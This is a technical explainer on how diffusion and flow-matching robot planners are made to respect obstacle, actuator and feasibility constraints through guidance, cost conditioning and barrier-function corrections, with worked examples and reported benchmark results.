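# Enforcing safety constraints on trajectories generated by diffusion planners

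## What does a diffusion planner produce, and what would make its plan safe?

A diffusion planner is a generative model that produces a whole trajectory for a robot or another controlled system by gradually removing noise from a random sequence of states. The technique comes from image generation. Römer, von Rohr and Schoellig (2024) explain in *Diffusion Predictive Control with Constraints* that it appeals to roboticists because a diffusion model can learn directly from varied demonstrations, including different ways of doing the same task, whereas classical predictive control needs a cost function that is often hard to write down. Generating the whole trajectory at once also avoids the errors that build up when a model predicts each state from the previous one.

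This process does not guarantee that the trajectory avoids obstacles, stays within the motors' limits or is feasible for the robot to follow. The three main remedies are guidance, barrier functions and projection, all of which act on the numbers that pass through the sampler.

### States, actions and a small example

The state s(k) collects whatever describes the system at time step k, typically positions and velocities. The action a(k) is the command to the actuators during that step. The dynamics f turn the two into the next state:

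s(k+1) = f(s(k), a(k))

A trajectory is a sequence of states over some horizon, often with the actions included. The plan is the trajectory that the model outputs, and the rollout is the sequence of states that the system actually passes through when it executes the plan.

Suppose a point robot moves in the plane. Its state is its position (x, y), its action is a displacement, and its dynamics are s(k+1) = s(k) + a(k). It can travel at most 0.25 per time step and must stay out of a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. The planner outputs 16 waypoints at height y = 0.1, with x running from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.2. The robot can make all fifteen moves, since each covers only 0.2, but the ten waypoints from x = −0.9 to x = 0.9 lie inside the disc. The straight line uses 3.0 units of travel and the limit allows 3.75, which leaves only 0.75 for a detour.

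### How the noise goes in and comes out

The standard diffusion method comes from *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020), which applied it to images. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner et al., 2022) introduced the planner Diffuser. Diffuser treats a trajectory as one array of numbers, much as an image model treats a picture. Each column holds the state and action for one time step. For the point robot, the array has 4 rows and 16 columns, 64 numbers in all.

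Training starts from a demonstration τ₀ and corrupts it. A schedule fixes a small noise variance βᵢ for each step i from 1 to N. Write αᵢ = 1 − βᵢ, and let ᾱᵢ be the product of all the α's up to step i, which falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. The noisy trajectory at step i is then

τᵢ = √ᾱᵢ · τ₀ + √(1 − ᾱᵢ) · ε

where ε is standard Gaussian noise of the same shape as the array. A neural network receives τᵢ and i and outputs an estimate ε̂ of the noise. The training loss is the squared error ‖ε − ε̂‖², averaged over demonstrations, steps and noise draws. No obstacle and no equation of motion appears anywhere in it.

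Sampling runs the other way. It starts from pure noise τ_N, and at every step the noise estimate gives the clean estimate, which is the model's current prediction of the finished plan:

τ̂₀ = (τᵢ − √(1 − ᾱᵢ) · ε̂) / √ᾱᵢ

This is the corruption formula solved for τ₀. The sampler then mixes the clean estimate with the current noisy trajectory and adds a small amount of fresh noise z:

τᵢ₋₁ = [√ᾱᵢ₋₁ · βᵢ / (1 − ᾱᵢ)] · τ̂₀ + [√αᵢ · (1 − ᾱᵢ₋₁) / (1 − ᾱᵢ)] · τᵢ + σᵢ · z

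Ho and colleagues write the denoising step in terms of the noise estimate, but *Tackling the Generative Learning Trilemma with Denoising Diffusion GANs* (2021) shows that this is equivalent to predicting the clean sample and then drawing a sample that is consistent with it and slightly less noisy than the current one. At the last step, the weight on the clean estimate τ̂₀ is 1, the weight on τ₁ is 0, and the sampler adds no noise, so the finished plan is the final clean estimate.

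A safety constraint has a clear meaning for the clean estimate, whose entries are positions, but a much less clear one for a noisy array. The clean estimate is therefore a natural place to intervene, although it is unreliable early in sampling because the formula multiplies any error in ε̂ by √(1 − ᾱᵢ)/√ᾱᵢ. When ᾱᵢ = 0.25, an error of 0.1 in the noise moves a coordinate by 0.17, enough to move the waypoint at x = 0.9, inside the disc, to x = 1.07, outside it. When ᾱᵢ = 0.01, the same error moves the coordinate by about 1.

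Flow matching, which Lipman, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling*, introduced, replaces the noise schedule with a path from noise to data. In the version that *Flow Matching Policy Optimization with Mirror Descent and Entropy Constraints* (2026) sets out, the path is a straight line. With η for the noise, τ* for the demonstration and t running from 0 to 1,

τₜ = (1 − t) · η + t · τ*

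The velocity along that line is τ* − η, and the network v(τₜ, t) learns to predict it under a squared-error loss. To sample, one draws a starting point η, which is the only source of randomness, and integrates dτ/dt = v(τ, t) from t = 0 to t = 1. Flow matching also has a clean estimate. *The Generation Phases of Flow Matching* (2025) gives it as τₜ + (1 − t) · v(τₜ, t), the point reached by continuing at the current velocity until t = 1. A correction that acts on a diffusion planner's clean estimate can therefore act on a flow-matching planner's too.

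Diffusion planners also do not need fresh noise at every step. *DDAT* (Bouvier, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) uses a sampler that is deterministic after the initial draw. Each step takes a weighted average of the current trajectory and the clean estimate, and the weight shifts towards the clean estimate as the noise level drops.

In both methods the ideal clean estimate is an average. For the straight path, *Beyond the Manifold Hypothesis* (2026) states that the best denoiser returns the expected clean sample given the noisy one. If half of the demonstrations pass above the disc and half below, a nearly pure noise array carries almost no information about which way the plan will go, so the ideal estimate is close to the average of the two routes, which runs through the middle of the disc. No demonstration does that, and the finished plan may not either, so a collision in an early clean estimate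 is weak evidence of a collision in the finished plan.

### Diffusion time and planning time

The formulas above contain two kinds of time. Diffusion time, the index i (or t in flow matching), tracks progress from noise to the finished plan. Planning time, the index k, gives a state's position in the plan and corresponds to time in the world. Each step of diffusion time changes all 16 waypoints at once.

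A half-denoised plan is therefore a noisy version of the whole journey, not the first half of it. If the planner works in the units of the example, neighbouring waypoints at ᾱᵢ = 0.5 lie about 1.25 apart on average, five times as far as the robot can travel in one time step. A rule that limits how far the sampler may shift a waypoint between two denoising steps does not limit the distance between that waypoint and its neighbour in the finished plan. Much confusion about what a "safe" sampler guarantees comes from applying statements about denoising steps to the plan's time steps, or the reverse.

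The notation in the literature makes it easy to confuse planning time with diffusion time. *SAD-Flower* (Huang, Lederer and colleagues, 2026), which plans with flow matching, uses k for planning time, while Römer and colleagues use k for diffusion time.

| Work | Diffusion time | Planning time |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | t, counting down to 0 | none (images) |
| *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* | i, counting down to 0 | t |
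| Römer and colleagues | k, counting down to 0 | t |
| Bouvier and colleagues | i, counting up from 0 | t |
| Huang and colleagues | t, from 0 up to 1 | k |

A trajectory with diffusion index 0 is a finished plan where the count runs down and pure noise where it runs up.

### From the plan to the motion

Designers have to choose what the array contains. If it holds only actions, the states are computed by running the actions through f, so every state is reachable by construction, at least according to f. But the quality of the plans suffers. Bouvier and colleagues observe that action sequences vary more and are less smooth than state sequences, which makes them harder to predict. Obstacle constraints also become more complicated, since the position at step 10 depends on all ten actions before it.

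If the array holds only states, the obstacle check is easy, but a separate controller must find actions that produce those states, and such actions may not exist. Diffuser generates both states and actions, which tend to agree because they agree in the training data, but nothing enforces the agreement. A joint plan for the point robot could list waypoints that go round the disc and displacements that lead straight through it. Someone checking only the waypoints would approve the plan, but the robot would execute the displacements. Römer and colleagues still choose the joint design because having states and actions in the same array lets them impose the dynamics on the pair.

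With most diffusion planners, the robot executes only part of each plan before replanning. Under receding-horizon control, the robot observes its current state, the planner samples a trajectory from there, and the robot executes the first action, then repeats the cycle. Diffuser's general algorithm works this way, though its developers ran whole plans without replanning in Maze2D, a maze-navigation benchmark. Some systems replan only every few steps. Bouvier and colleagues attribute replanning on underactuated robots, which have fewer independent actuators than ways of moving, to a defect in the plans: the robot reaches a different state from the planned one, so the planner has to start over.

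Full replanning takes much more computation. Diffuser used 20 or 100 denoising steps depending on the task, for plans of 32 to 384 time steps. With 20 denoising steps, the point robot's fifteen moves would take 300 network evaluations with full replanning and 20 without it. Replanning keeps old errors from accumulating, but it cannot undo an action that has already moved the robot into the disc.

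### Four requirements

Let the safe set be the states with b(s) ≥ 0 for some function b (many papers write b(x), with x for the state). For the disc, b = x² + y² − 1, which is −0.98 at the waypoint (0.1, 0.1) and 0.22 at (1.1, 0.1). Let A be the set of actions that the actuators can deliver. Huang and colleagues define three requirements that every plan should meet at every planning step, and execution adds one more:

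- safe states: b(s(k)) ≥ 0
- action limits: a(k) ∈ A
- dynamic feasibility: s(k+1) = f(s(k), a(k))
- a safe rollout: b(ŝ(k)) ≥ 0, where ŝ(k) is the state that the system really reaches

When a plan contains only states, dynamic feasibility means that some allowed action leads from each state to the next. Equivalently, the state after s(k) must lie in the reachable set of s(k), which is the set of all states f(s(k), a) with a in A. For the point robot, the reachable set is a disc of radius 0.25 around the current position. The straight plan passes this test and respects the action limits, so the only requirement it fails is that every state be safe.

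Terminology varies between papers. Huang and colleagues use "admissibility" for action limits and "dynamic consistency" for feasibility. Bouvier and colleagues combine the two, calling a trajectory "admissible" when allowed actions can produce it.

If a plan meets the first three requirements, starts from the robot's true state and uses a perfect f, then the rollout reproduces the plan and is safe as well. Real systems do not grant the last condition. Römer and colleagues model the true motion as

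ŝ(k+1) = f(ŝ(k), a(k)) + w(k), with ‖w(k)‖ ≤ γ

where w is the model mismatch, the gap between the predicted next state and the one that occurs. With γ = 0.01, the point robot could end up to 0.15 away from its plan after fifteen moves without replanning, so a route that clears the disc by 0.05 offers no security. An infeasible plan has a more basic problem. The rollout must depart from it even when w is zero, and the safety of the planned states then tells us little about where the robot will go.

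### Why safe demonstrations are not enough

Training the planner only on safe and feasible trajectories helps but does not guarantee safety. Römer and colleagues say that such a planner implicitly favours trajectories that satisfy the same constraints as the demonstrations, but that the controlled system may still violate them, because denoising is random and the network only approximates the distribution behind the data.

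How much the approximation matters depends on the requirement. Obstacle avoidance is an inequality and can tolerate some error. If every demonstration clears the disc by 0.3, a planning error of 0.05 does no harm. Efficient demonstrations, however, tend to pass very close to the obstacle because the shortest path around it touches it, so small errors can put waypoints inside. Dynamic feasibility is an equation and usually has no margin for error. Consider a cart on a rail, with position and velocity as its state and a force as its only action. The states it can reach in one step form a short line segment in a two-dimensional plane, and any error perpendicular to that segment makes a sampled next state unreachable. Bouvier and colleagues explain that, in general, the reachable set typically has far fewer dimensions than the state space and changes with the state, so learning to sample only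 from it is extremely hard.

Constraints that appear only after training are harder to satisfy. Römer and colleagues call a constraint novel when one cannot assume that the demonstrations satisfy it, and they give moving obstacles and changed torque or velocity limits as examples. Suppose someone put the disc in place after the point robot's planner had learned from straight runs across open floor. The straight plan is then a faithful sample of what the planner learned, and more data of the same kind would only make it more likely. Drawing many plans and keeping those that miss the disc works if a fair share of them do. If one plan in a thousand does, each usable plan takes a thousand samples on average, and if none does, the search never ends. Collecting new demonstrations and retraining for every new obstacle is hardly practical for a robot that is already moving. The remaining option is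 to correct the samples themselves, but this pushes them towards plans that the training data made improbable, where the network has had the fewest examples of motion that a robot can follow.

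## Can gradients or conditioning steer the samples into the safe set?

Guidance leaves the trained network unchanged and adjusts the sample towards safety at each denoising step. *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (2025) combines guidance that discourages collisions with guidance that discourages leaving the drivable area. Conditioning instead trains the network with a description of the desired plan, such as a limit on accumulated cost, as an extra input. Either method makes safe plans more likely, but individual samples can still be unsafe.

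### How guidance shifts the denoising step

An unguided step draws τᵢ₋₁ from a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ² in every coordinate. The mean is the mixture of clean estimate and noisy trajectory given earlier. Let "safe" be the event that the finished plan satisfies every constraint. Bayes' rule then gives the step that a sampler should take if it wants only safe plans:

p(τᵢ₋₁ | τᵢ, safe) ∝ p(τᵢ₋₁ | τᵢ) · p(safe | τᵢ₋₁)

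The last factor is the probability that denoising from τᵢ₋₁ will end in a safe plan. It rarely has a usable formula, so guidance replaces its logarithm with a first-order expansion around μ:

log p(safe | τ) ≈ log p(safe | μ) + (τ − μ)ᵀg, where g = ∇ log p(safe | τ) at τ = μ

Adding this to the logarithm of the Gaussian and completing the square gives

−‖τ − μ‖²/(2σ²) + (τ − μ)ᵀg = −‖τ − (μ + σ²g)‖²/(2σ²) + constant

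The guided step is therefore a Gaussian with the same variance and a shifted mean, μ + σ²∇ log p(safe | τ).

The expansion is accurate only if the log-probability is nearly linear within about σ of μ. For a hard constraint on a finished plan, the log-probability is far from linear because it jumps from 0 for a safe plan to minus infinity for an unsafe one, so its gradient is either zero or undefined. Designers replace the constraint with a smooth cost, which provides a usable gradient but no longer rules out unsafe plans.

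### Turning an obstacle into a cost

A common choice is p(safe | τ) ∝ exp(−λJ(τ)), where J is a cost that equals zero for safe plans and λ is a weight. The shift then becomes −σ²λ∇J. For the point robot and the disc, one natural cost adds up the violations of b = x² + y² − 1 over the waypoints:

J(τ) = Σₖ max(0, −b(s(k)))

A waypoint outside the disc gets no push, while one inside moves by σ²λ · (2x, 2y), directly away from the centre. With κ = σ²λ, a single push moves the inside waypoint from (x, y) to (1 + 2κ) · (x, y).

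The straight plan has waypoints at (0.9, 0.1), just inside the disc, and at (0.1, 0.1), near the centre. A push with κ = 0.052 moves the outer waypoint to the boundary but the inner one only to (0.11, 0.11). Moving the inner one out of the disc in a single push takes κ = 3.04, which sends the outer one to (6.4, 0.7), more than five units beyond the disc. The same push leaves the waypoints that started at x = −0.1 and x = 0.1 about 1.4 apart, although the robot can travel only 0.25 per time step.

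A better cost reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If J measures each waypoint's depth inside the disc, every waypoint gets a push of the same length. The inner waypoint needs a push of 0.86 to reach the boundary, and the same push carries the outer one 0.76 past it. If J measures the squared depth, the push shrinks as a waypoint nears the boundary, so it overshoots less. But the network pulls the waypoint back towards the straight lines in its training data, and the two forces balance at a point still inside the disc.

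A real sampler spreads the guidance over many denoising steps, so it does less damage than these one-step figures suggest. The waypoints still conflict because they all share one guidance weight.

### Noisy sample or clean estimate?

The derivation evaluates the gradient at μ, which is still a noisy trajectory. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints* (Lin, Tang et al., 2023) instead evaluates it at the current noisy sample τᵢ. The disc's cost means little for noisy positions, and a learned cost is harder still because a network must predict the cost of a finished plan from a noisy one. *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that the correlation between predicted and true accumulated cost was low and unstable across several tasks.

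The alternative is to compute the cost of the clean estimate and differentiate back through the network:

∇J(τ̂₀(τᵢ)) = (∂τ̂₀/∂τᵢ)ᵀ · ∇J(τ̂₀)

The obstacle cost now applies to something that resembles a plan, but every guided step requires a backward pass through the network. This version also treats an average of possible plans as a single plan, so early in sampling the gradient can push the sample away from a collision that the finished plan would not have contained.

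Late guidance avoids much of this trouble. *G2DP* (2026), which guides a driving planner with a grid of collision risks, varied the guidance weight and the range of denoising steps in which guidance acted. Guidance near the end was consistently more effective than guidance that started earlier. But σ² shrinks towards the end, so the derived formula weakens the guidance just as the waypoints settle. Mizuta and Leung (2024) drop the factor σ² in *CoBL-Diffusion* for this reason. The guidance then stays effective, but it is no longer the shift derived from Bayes' rule.

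### Choosing the weight

*CAPE* (2025), a paper on collision avoidance for robot policies, states that guidance pushes samples away from the training distribution when it is strong and fails to prevent collisions when it is weak. It adds that MPD, an earlier planner, is so sensitive to its one guidance weight that it often needs tuning for each environment.

Driving results show the same pattern. In *G2DP*, a weight of 0.2 brought smaller gains than larger weights. The planner in *Safe and Stylized Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Driving via Diffusion Model* (2026) adjusts its weights to the situation and scored 91.83 on the nuPlan driving benchmark. With the collision weight fixed at 0.6 and the speed weight at 0.4, the score fell to 80.70, though this was the only fixed pair compared and another might have done better. Even a weight that works can leave most collisions in place. *PC-Diffuser*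 (2026) reports that a planner with classifier guidance still crashed in 74.29% of the scenarios where the unguided planner always crashed.

### CoBL-Diffusion: guiding the controls

CoBL-Diffusion avoids one problem from the disc example, where the push moved neighbouring waypoints apart. Its array holds only actions, here called controls, so the states stay consistent with the modelled dynamics at every stage of denoising.

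Two rewards supply the guidance. The safety reward comes from a control barrier function, which limits how fast the robot may lose clearance from an obstacle. With the robot at s, the obstacle at o and a barrier radius r, the function is h = ‖s − o‖² − r², and the reward is

W_barrier = dh/dt + φ(h)

where φ is an increasing function with φ(0) = 0. A positive reward means that the clearance is shrinking no faster than the rule allows, and at the barrier itself it may not shrink at all. The goal reward comes from a control Lyapunov function, here the squared distance to the goal, V = ‖s − s_goal‖², which has to fall fast enough:

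W_goal = −dV/dt − φ(V)

In the experiments, the control is the robot's velocity. The gradient of W_barrier with respect to that velocity is 2(s − o), which points away from the obstacle, and the gradient of W_goal is −2(s − s_goal), which points towards the goal.

Each denoising step then proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the states from the current noisy controls and the known start.
2. Evaluate both rewards at every planning step, and set the gradient to zero wherever the reward is already positive.
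3. Add the weighted gradients to the controls and recompute the states.
4. Overwrite the first and last states with the true start and goal, and pass states and controls to the network, which produces the next, less noisy controls.

If the barrier reward were positive throughout the finished plan, barrier function theory would rule out a collision, but nothing in the loop ensures that it is positive. The network acts after the last gradient step and can undo part of it. Mizuta and Leung chose this design over solving a small optimisation problem at every step, which would enforce the barrier conditions but takes more computation and may have no solution. The algorithm also does not enforce action limits.

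The method adds less noise to the early controls than to the late ones because early control errors affect every later state. Mizuta and Leung trained the model on 276,874 eight-second pedestrian trajectories and tested it in two settings. In the first, a single obstacle approaches the robot head-on. In the second, the robot crosses a recorded scene with eight pedestrians and has access to their complete future paths. They ran 200 simulations of the second setting, spread over eight goals. The goal error is the distance in metres between the robot's final position and the goal.

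| Planner | Collisions, one obstacle | Goal error | Collisions, pedestrians | Goal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoBL-Diffusion | 0% | 0.20 | 0.5% | 0.41 |
| No goal reward | 6% | 1.36 | 20% | 3.60 |
| Distance reward in place of the barrier reward | 4% | 0.13 | 42.5% | 1.10 |
| Discrete-time versions of both rewards | 8% | 0.18 | 48% | 0.38 |
| Diffuser, corrected afterwards with a barrier function | 0% | 2.06 | 29% | 7.94 |
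| Straight line, corrected with a barrier function | 0% | 0.13 | 62.5% | 0.07 |
| Velocity Obstacle (classical geometric method) | 0% | 0.33 | 0% | 0.31 |

The barrier reward clearly beats a reward based only on distance among pedestrians, presumably because it accounts for relative motion. Guiding the plan during generation also beats correcting Diffuser's plan afterwards, which avoided the single obstacle but missed the goal by two metres. The classical method, however, had no collisions in either setting and came closer to the goals in the pedestrian setting. CoBL-Diffusion's advantage over the classical method is smoothness. Its largest jump in velocity averaged 0.65 among pedestrians, compared with 1.78 for the classical method.

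Mizuta and Leung also adjusted the weights for the pedestrian scene, cutting the goal coefficient from 0.1 to 0.01 and leaving the barrier coefficient at 0.3 to emphasise safety among more obstacles. The discrete-time version in principle suits a discrete-time plan better, but it steers more aggressively, which they suspect is because its goal reward has a stronger influence.

A real robot has to predict where pedestrians will walk. The collision rate was 4% when the planner was given the first two seconds of their paths and assumed constant velocity afterwards. It rose to 19.5% when the planner was given only their current positions and velocities. Planning took 4.8 seconds on average, so the planner could not easily replan often enough to make up for the poor predictions.

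### Limits on accumulated cost

Offline safe reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed dataset without further trials, usually expresses safety as a budget. Each step incurs a cost c ≥ 0, and the accumulated cost of a trajectory is

C(τ) = Σₖ γᵏ · c(s(k), a(k))

where γ is a discount factor, at most 1. The usual constraint, as Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CDCP*, write it, limits the expected cost: E[C(τ)] ≤ B for a budget B. Lin and colleagues ask for more, namely C(τ) ≤ B for every trajectory that the policy produces.

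Suppose the point robot incurs a cost of 1 for each waypoint inside the disc, with no discounting. The straight plan has a total cost of 10. A planner that follows it through the disc on a fifth of its runs and avoids the disc on the rest has an expected cost of 2, so it still satisfies a budget of 2 on expected cost. A budget of 2 on every trajectory excludes the straight plan but permits a route with two waypoints inside the disc. Only a budget of zero on every trajectory matches the requirement that every state be safe.

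*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* points out that most offline methods enforce safety constraints only in expectation, which can permit unsafe outcomes. Limiting the average may be enough for machine wear or advertising spending, but it is not enough for collisions.

### What the budget planners sample from

TREBI, the planner of Lin and colleagues, starts from an ideal distribution that gives zero probability to every trajectory over budget and reweights the rest by exp(ρR(τ)), where R is the return (the accumulated reward) and ρ sets how much it counts. This distribution can stay within a Kullback–Leibler divergence ε of the training data only if at least a fraction e^(−ε) of the data meets the budget, or about 14% for ε = 2.

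The zero probabilities have no useful gradient, so TREBI substitutes a penalty with weight n and samples from

p(τ) · exp(ρ · [R(τ) − n · max(0, C(τ) − B)])

where p is the distribution the planner learned. While the predicted cost is within budget, only the reward gradient acts. Above the budget, the sampler also subtracts n times the cost gradient. After each executed action the remaining budget changes from B to (B − c)/γ, so a robot that has already incurred cost plans more cautiously.

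In theory, the probability of exceeding the budget falls to zero as n grows. In a pendulum task, raising n helped at first, but extreme values such as 10,000 made both the cost and the return worse. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the loss of the smoothness that gradient guidance relies on. As n grows, the target distribution improves but the first-order sampler gets worse at reaching it, which is another form of the overshoot in the disc example.

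Conditioning does without a separate cost gradient. *Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?* (2022) introduced Decision Diffuser, which feeds the desired return to the denoising network and outperformed Diffuser on several benchmarks. In the usual form, classifier-free guidance, one network learns to predict noise both with a condition y and without it, and the sampler extrapolates from one prediction past the other:

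ε̂ = (1 + ω) · ε̂(τᵢ, y) − ω · ε̂(τᵢ, no condition)

By Bayes' rule, the difference between the two predictions is proportional to the gradient of log p(y | τᵢ), so this is still guidance, but the gradient comes from the generative model itself. ω is the guidance weight. The method needs data with cost labels. If someone adds the disc after training, the old labels don't account for it, whereas a hand-written obstacle cost can include it immediately.

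Constrained Decision Diffuser conditions on cost as well as return. It samples from p(τ | C = B, R = R_max(B)), where R_max(B) is the highest return achievable at cost B (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory-Constrained Diffusion Planning*). This requires estimating R_max(B) for every budget B. If the estimate is too high, the planner conditions on a return that no trajectory with cost B can achieve.

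Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) also conditions on cost and return, but uses a sequence model instead of diffusion. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that CDT's actual costs and returns differ from the requested ones; sometimes CDT violates the constraint, and sometimes it is too cautious. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that requesting a high return at a low cost is unreliable when the data contain few trajectories with both.

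The Trajectory-Constrained Diffusion Planner of Zhang and colleagues treats the two goals differently. It conditions on the cost limit and uses a gradient for the return, so its target is

p(τ | C ≤ B) · exp(ρR(τ))

The method does not require guessing R_max(B), and it uses the same ρ for every budget. Zhang and colleagues state that it beat the other methods on most tasks in DSRL, a benchmark for offline safe reinforcement learning, but their three-page abstract gives no figures for it or for Constrained Decision Diffuser.

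### Returns and costs against the budget

Chen and colleagues tested SDGD, a planner with the same division of labour, on 38 DSRL tasks with an accumulated-cost limit of 10. In the table, a cost of 1 is exactly at the limit. FISOR, the method from *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, is designed for zero violations.

| Method | Tasks within the limit | Average return | Average cost |
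|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 16 of 38 | 0.41 | 2.61 |
| TREBI | 15 of 38 | 0.28 | 1.94 |
| FISOR | 27 of 38 | 0.35 | 1.90 |
| SDGD | 36 of 38 | 0.33 | 0.70 |

TREBI's cost ranged from zero on some tasks to 7.39 times the limit on another. SDGD did better than TREBI on both cost and return, so its low cost did not come from giving up return. When Chen and colleagues swapped the roles, using a gradient for cost and conditioning for return, the planner exceeded the cost limit on every task they tried. The developers ran the competing methods themselves, under a stricter limit than the benchmark normally sets.

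Each task's cost is also averaged over 20 episodes and three random seeds, so a task counts as safe if the average is within the limit, even if individual episodes exceed it. *Model-Based Diffusion Sampling for Predictive Control in Offline Decision Making* (2025) likewise reports averages over 60 trials for each budget. Lin and colleagues did count individual violations in an online advertising system, where the constraint was a minimum return on spending. TREBI still violated it in 14.69% of trajectories, though the four other methods did so in 18.66% to 22.94%.

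Chen and colleagues also measured cost at different guidance weights in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. Each column of the table shows a different conditioning strength ω, and each cell gives the return, then the cost.

| Reward weight | ω = 1 | ω = 2 | ω = 4 | ω = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.39, 0.14 | 0.40, 0.13 | 0.41, 0.11 | 0.41, 0.11 |
| 0.02 | 0.42, 0.39 | 0.42, 0.36 | 0.43, 0.30 | 0.43, 0.16 |
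| 0.04 | 0.49, 0.78 | 0.44, 0.59 | 0.42, 0.41 | 0.35, 0.18 |
| 0.08 | 0.51, 1.84 | 0.46, 0.87 | 0.45, 0.52 | 0.31, 0.21 |

Fifteen of the sixteen settings stay within the limit, so this planner tolerates a wide range of weights. Return and cost still trade off at the extremes of that range. With weak conditioning, raising the reward weight from 0.04 to 0.08 adds 0.02 to the return but more than doubles the cost. With the strongest conditioning, the cost stays low but the return falls to 0.31.

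Chen and colleagues attribute the rising cost to data in which high returns and high costs occur together, so steering samples towards one also steers them towards the other. To counter this, they lower the reward labels of trajectories that incur any cost in their first few steps, which the robot will execute before it replans.

Stronger classifier-free guidance had a much smaller effect in *WAM-Diff* (2025), a driving model that fills in masked symbols instead of removing Gaussian noise. The no-collision score rose from 97.0 out of 100 without guidance to 97.7 at a guidance scale of 7, and it was no higher at 7 than at 5.

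## How do barrier functions force a plan to end inside the safe set?

A barrier function b turns safety into an inequality that every denoising update must satisfy, whereas guidance pushes each update towards safety without checking whether the push is large enough. The sampler changes each update only as much as needed to satisfy the inequality. If the inequality holds throughout sampling, every waypoint of the finished plan satisfies b ≥ 0. However, the inequality treats each waypoint separately, so it doesn't keep neighbouring waypoints within reach of each other.

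### The barrier condition for a robot

Control barrier functions come from control theory, where they act on a moving robot. In continuous time, write the dynamics as ds/dt = F(s) + G(s)·a, where F is the motion without any action and G the effect of the action a. The function b is a control barrier function if in every safe state some allowed action satisfies

∇b(s) · (F(s) + G(s)·a) + α(b(s)) ≥ 0

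where α, like φ in CoBL-Diffusion's barrier reward, is an increasing function that is zero at zero. CoBL-Diffusion only encourages this inequality. If it always holds, b falls no faster than α(b), and a robot that starts inside the safe set stays inside. With the common choice α(b) = εb, the value of b after time t is at least b(0) · e^(−εt).

Suppose ε is 1 and the point robot, which chooses its velocity, heads right along y = 0.1 towards the disc. At x = −1.5, b is 1.26 and falls at 3 times the robot's speed, so the robot can move at up to 0.42. At x = −1.1, b is 0.22 and the limit is 0.1. The robot has to slow down as it approaches, but it can circle the disc at any speed because circling doesn't change b.

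Some allowed action must be able to satisfy the barrier condition. For the cart on a rail, when b encodes a position limit, its first derivative depends on velocity, and the force appears only in the second derivative. Engineers then use a high-order barrier function, which differentiates b until the action appears. If the cart is already moving too fast to stop before the limit, no allowed force satisfies the condition.

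### The same condition along diffusion time

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDiffuser*, moved the condition from the robot to the sampler. They treat each waypoint p as a small system that moves through diffusion time, and the denoising update plays the part of the control. In a step of length Δ the waypoint moves by Δ · ν, and the network's own choice of ν is

ν_model = (pᵢ₋₁ − pᵢ) / Δ

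where pᵢ is the waypoint before the step and pᵢ₋₁ the waypoint that the sampler has just drawn. The robot's dynamics have dropped out. F is zero, G is the identity, and ν has no upper limit.

The revised version that Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, requires

∇b(p) · ν + ε(b(p) − γ) ≥ 0

for every waypoint, with a small margin γ > 0. Sampling starts from noise, so many waypoints begin outside the safe set. For them the second term is negative, and b has to rise at a rate of at least ε(γ − b).

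Many choices of ν satisfy this. To disturb the model as little as possible, the sampler solves a quadratic program at the end of each denoising step: minimise ‖ν − ν_model‖² subject to the condition at every waypoint. The constraints are linear in ν because b and its gradient are fixed numbers during the step. With one obstacle, each waypoint has the solution

ν = ν_model + [max(0, c) / ‖∇b‖²] · ∇b, where c = −ε(b − γ) − ∇b · ν_model

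The number c measures how far the network's update falls short of the condition. If c is zero or negative, the update is left unchanged. With several obstacles, a numerical solver can handle all the constraints, or a closed-form solution can handle the two that are most violated or closest to being violated.

Because the correction comes after the network evaluation and the fresh noise, neither can undo it in the last step, unlike in CoBL-Diffusion.

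### Why the shortfall vanishes

Let V = γ − b be a waypoint's shortfall, and let u be the diffusion time elapsed since sampling began, running from 0 to N. The condition says that dV/du ≤ −εV. The shortfall therefore shrinks at least as fast as an exponential:

V(u) ≤ V(0) · e^(−εu)

At the end of sampling this gives

γ − b(end) ≤ (γ − b(start)) · e^(−εN)

If γ is at least as large as the right-hand side, then b(end) ≥ 0 and the waypoint is safe. If a waypoint starts with b ≥ γ, its value of b never falls below γ, by the same argument as for a robot.

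The maze experiment used N = 256, ε = 1 and γ = 0.01, which makes the factor e^(−εN) about 10⁻¹¹¹. At this decay rate, a waypoint near the centre of the disc, with a shortfall of about 1, would reach b ≥ 0 in fewer than five units of diffusion time.

The proof works because of the margin γ. The 2023 version had no margin, so exponential convergence alone moved an unsafe waypoint towards the boundary b = 0 but never across it. Xiao and colleagues relied on random noise to push it across and claimed safety with "almost probability 1". They also ran 50 extra denoising steps in the maze. With the margin, the waypoint converges towards b = γ and crosses b = 0 on the way.

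*Safe Flow Matching* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) objects that barrier functions assume a start inside the safe set, which pure noise does not provide. This objection applies to the ordinary barrier condition but not to the 2025 theorem, whose proof covers unsafe starts as a separate case.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem assumes the condition holds at every step. At the centre of the disc the gradient of b is zero, and no ν can satisfy the condition. Random noise often puts a waypoint near the centre, though almost never exactly on it.

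### One step on the disc

The straight plan has a waypoint at (−0.7, 0.1), where b = −0.5 and ∇b = (−1.4, 0.2). With ε = 1, γ = 0.01, a step of length 1 and no motion from the network, the condition requires ∇b · ν ≥ 0.51. Since ‖∇b‖² = 2, the smallest ν that satisfies it is 0.255 · (−1.4, 0.2) = (−0.357, 0.051). This moves the waypoint to (−1.057, 0.151), where b is about 0.14.

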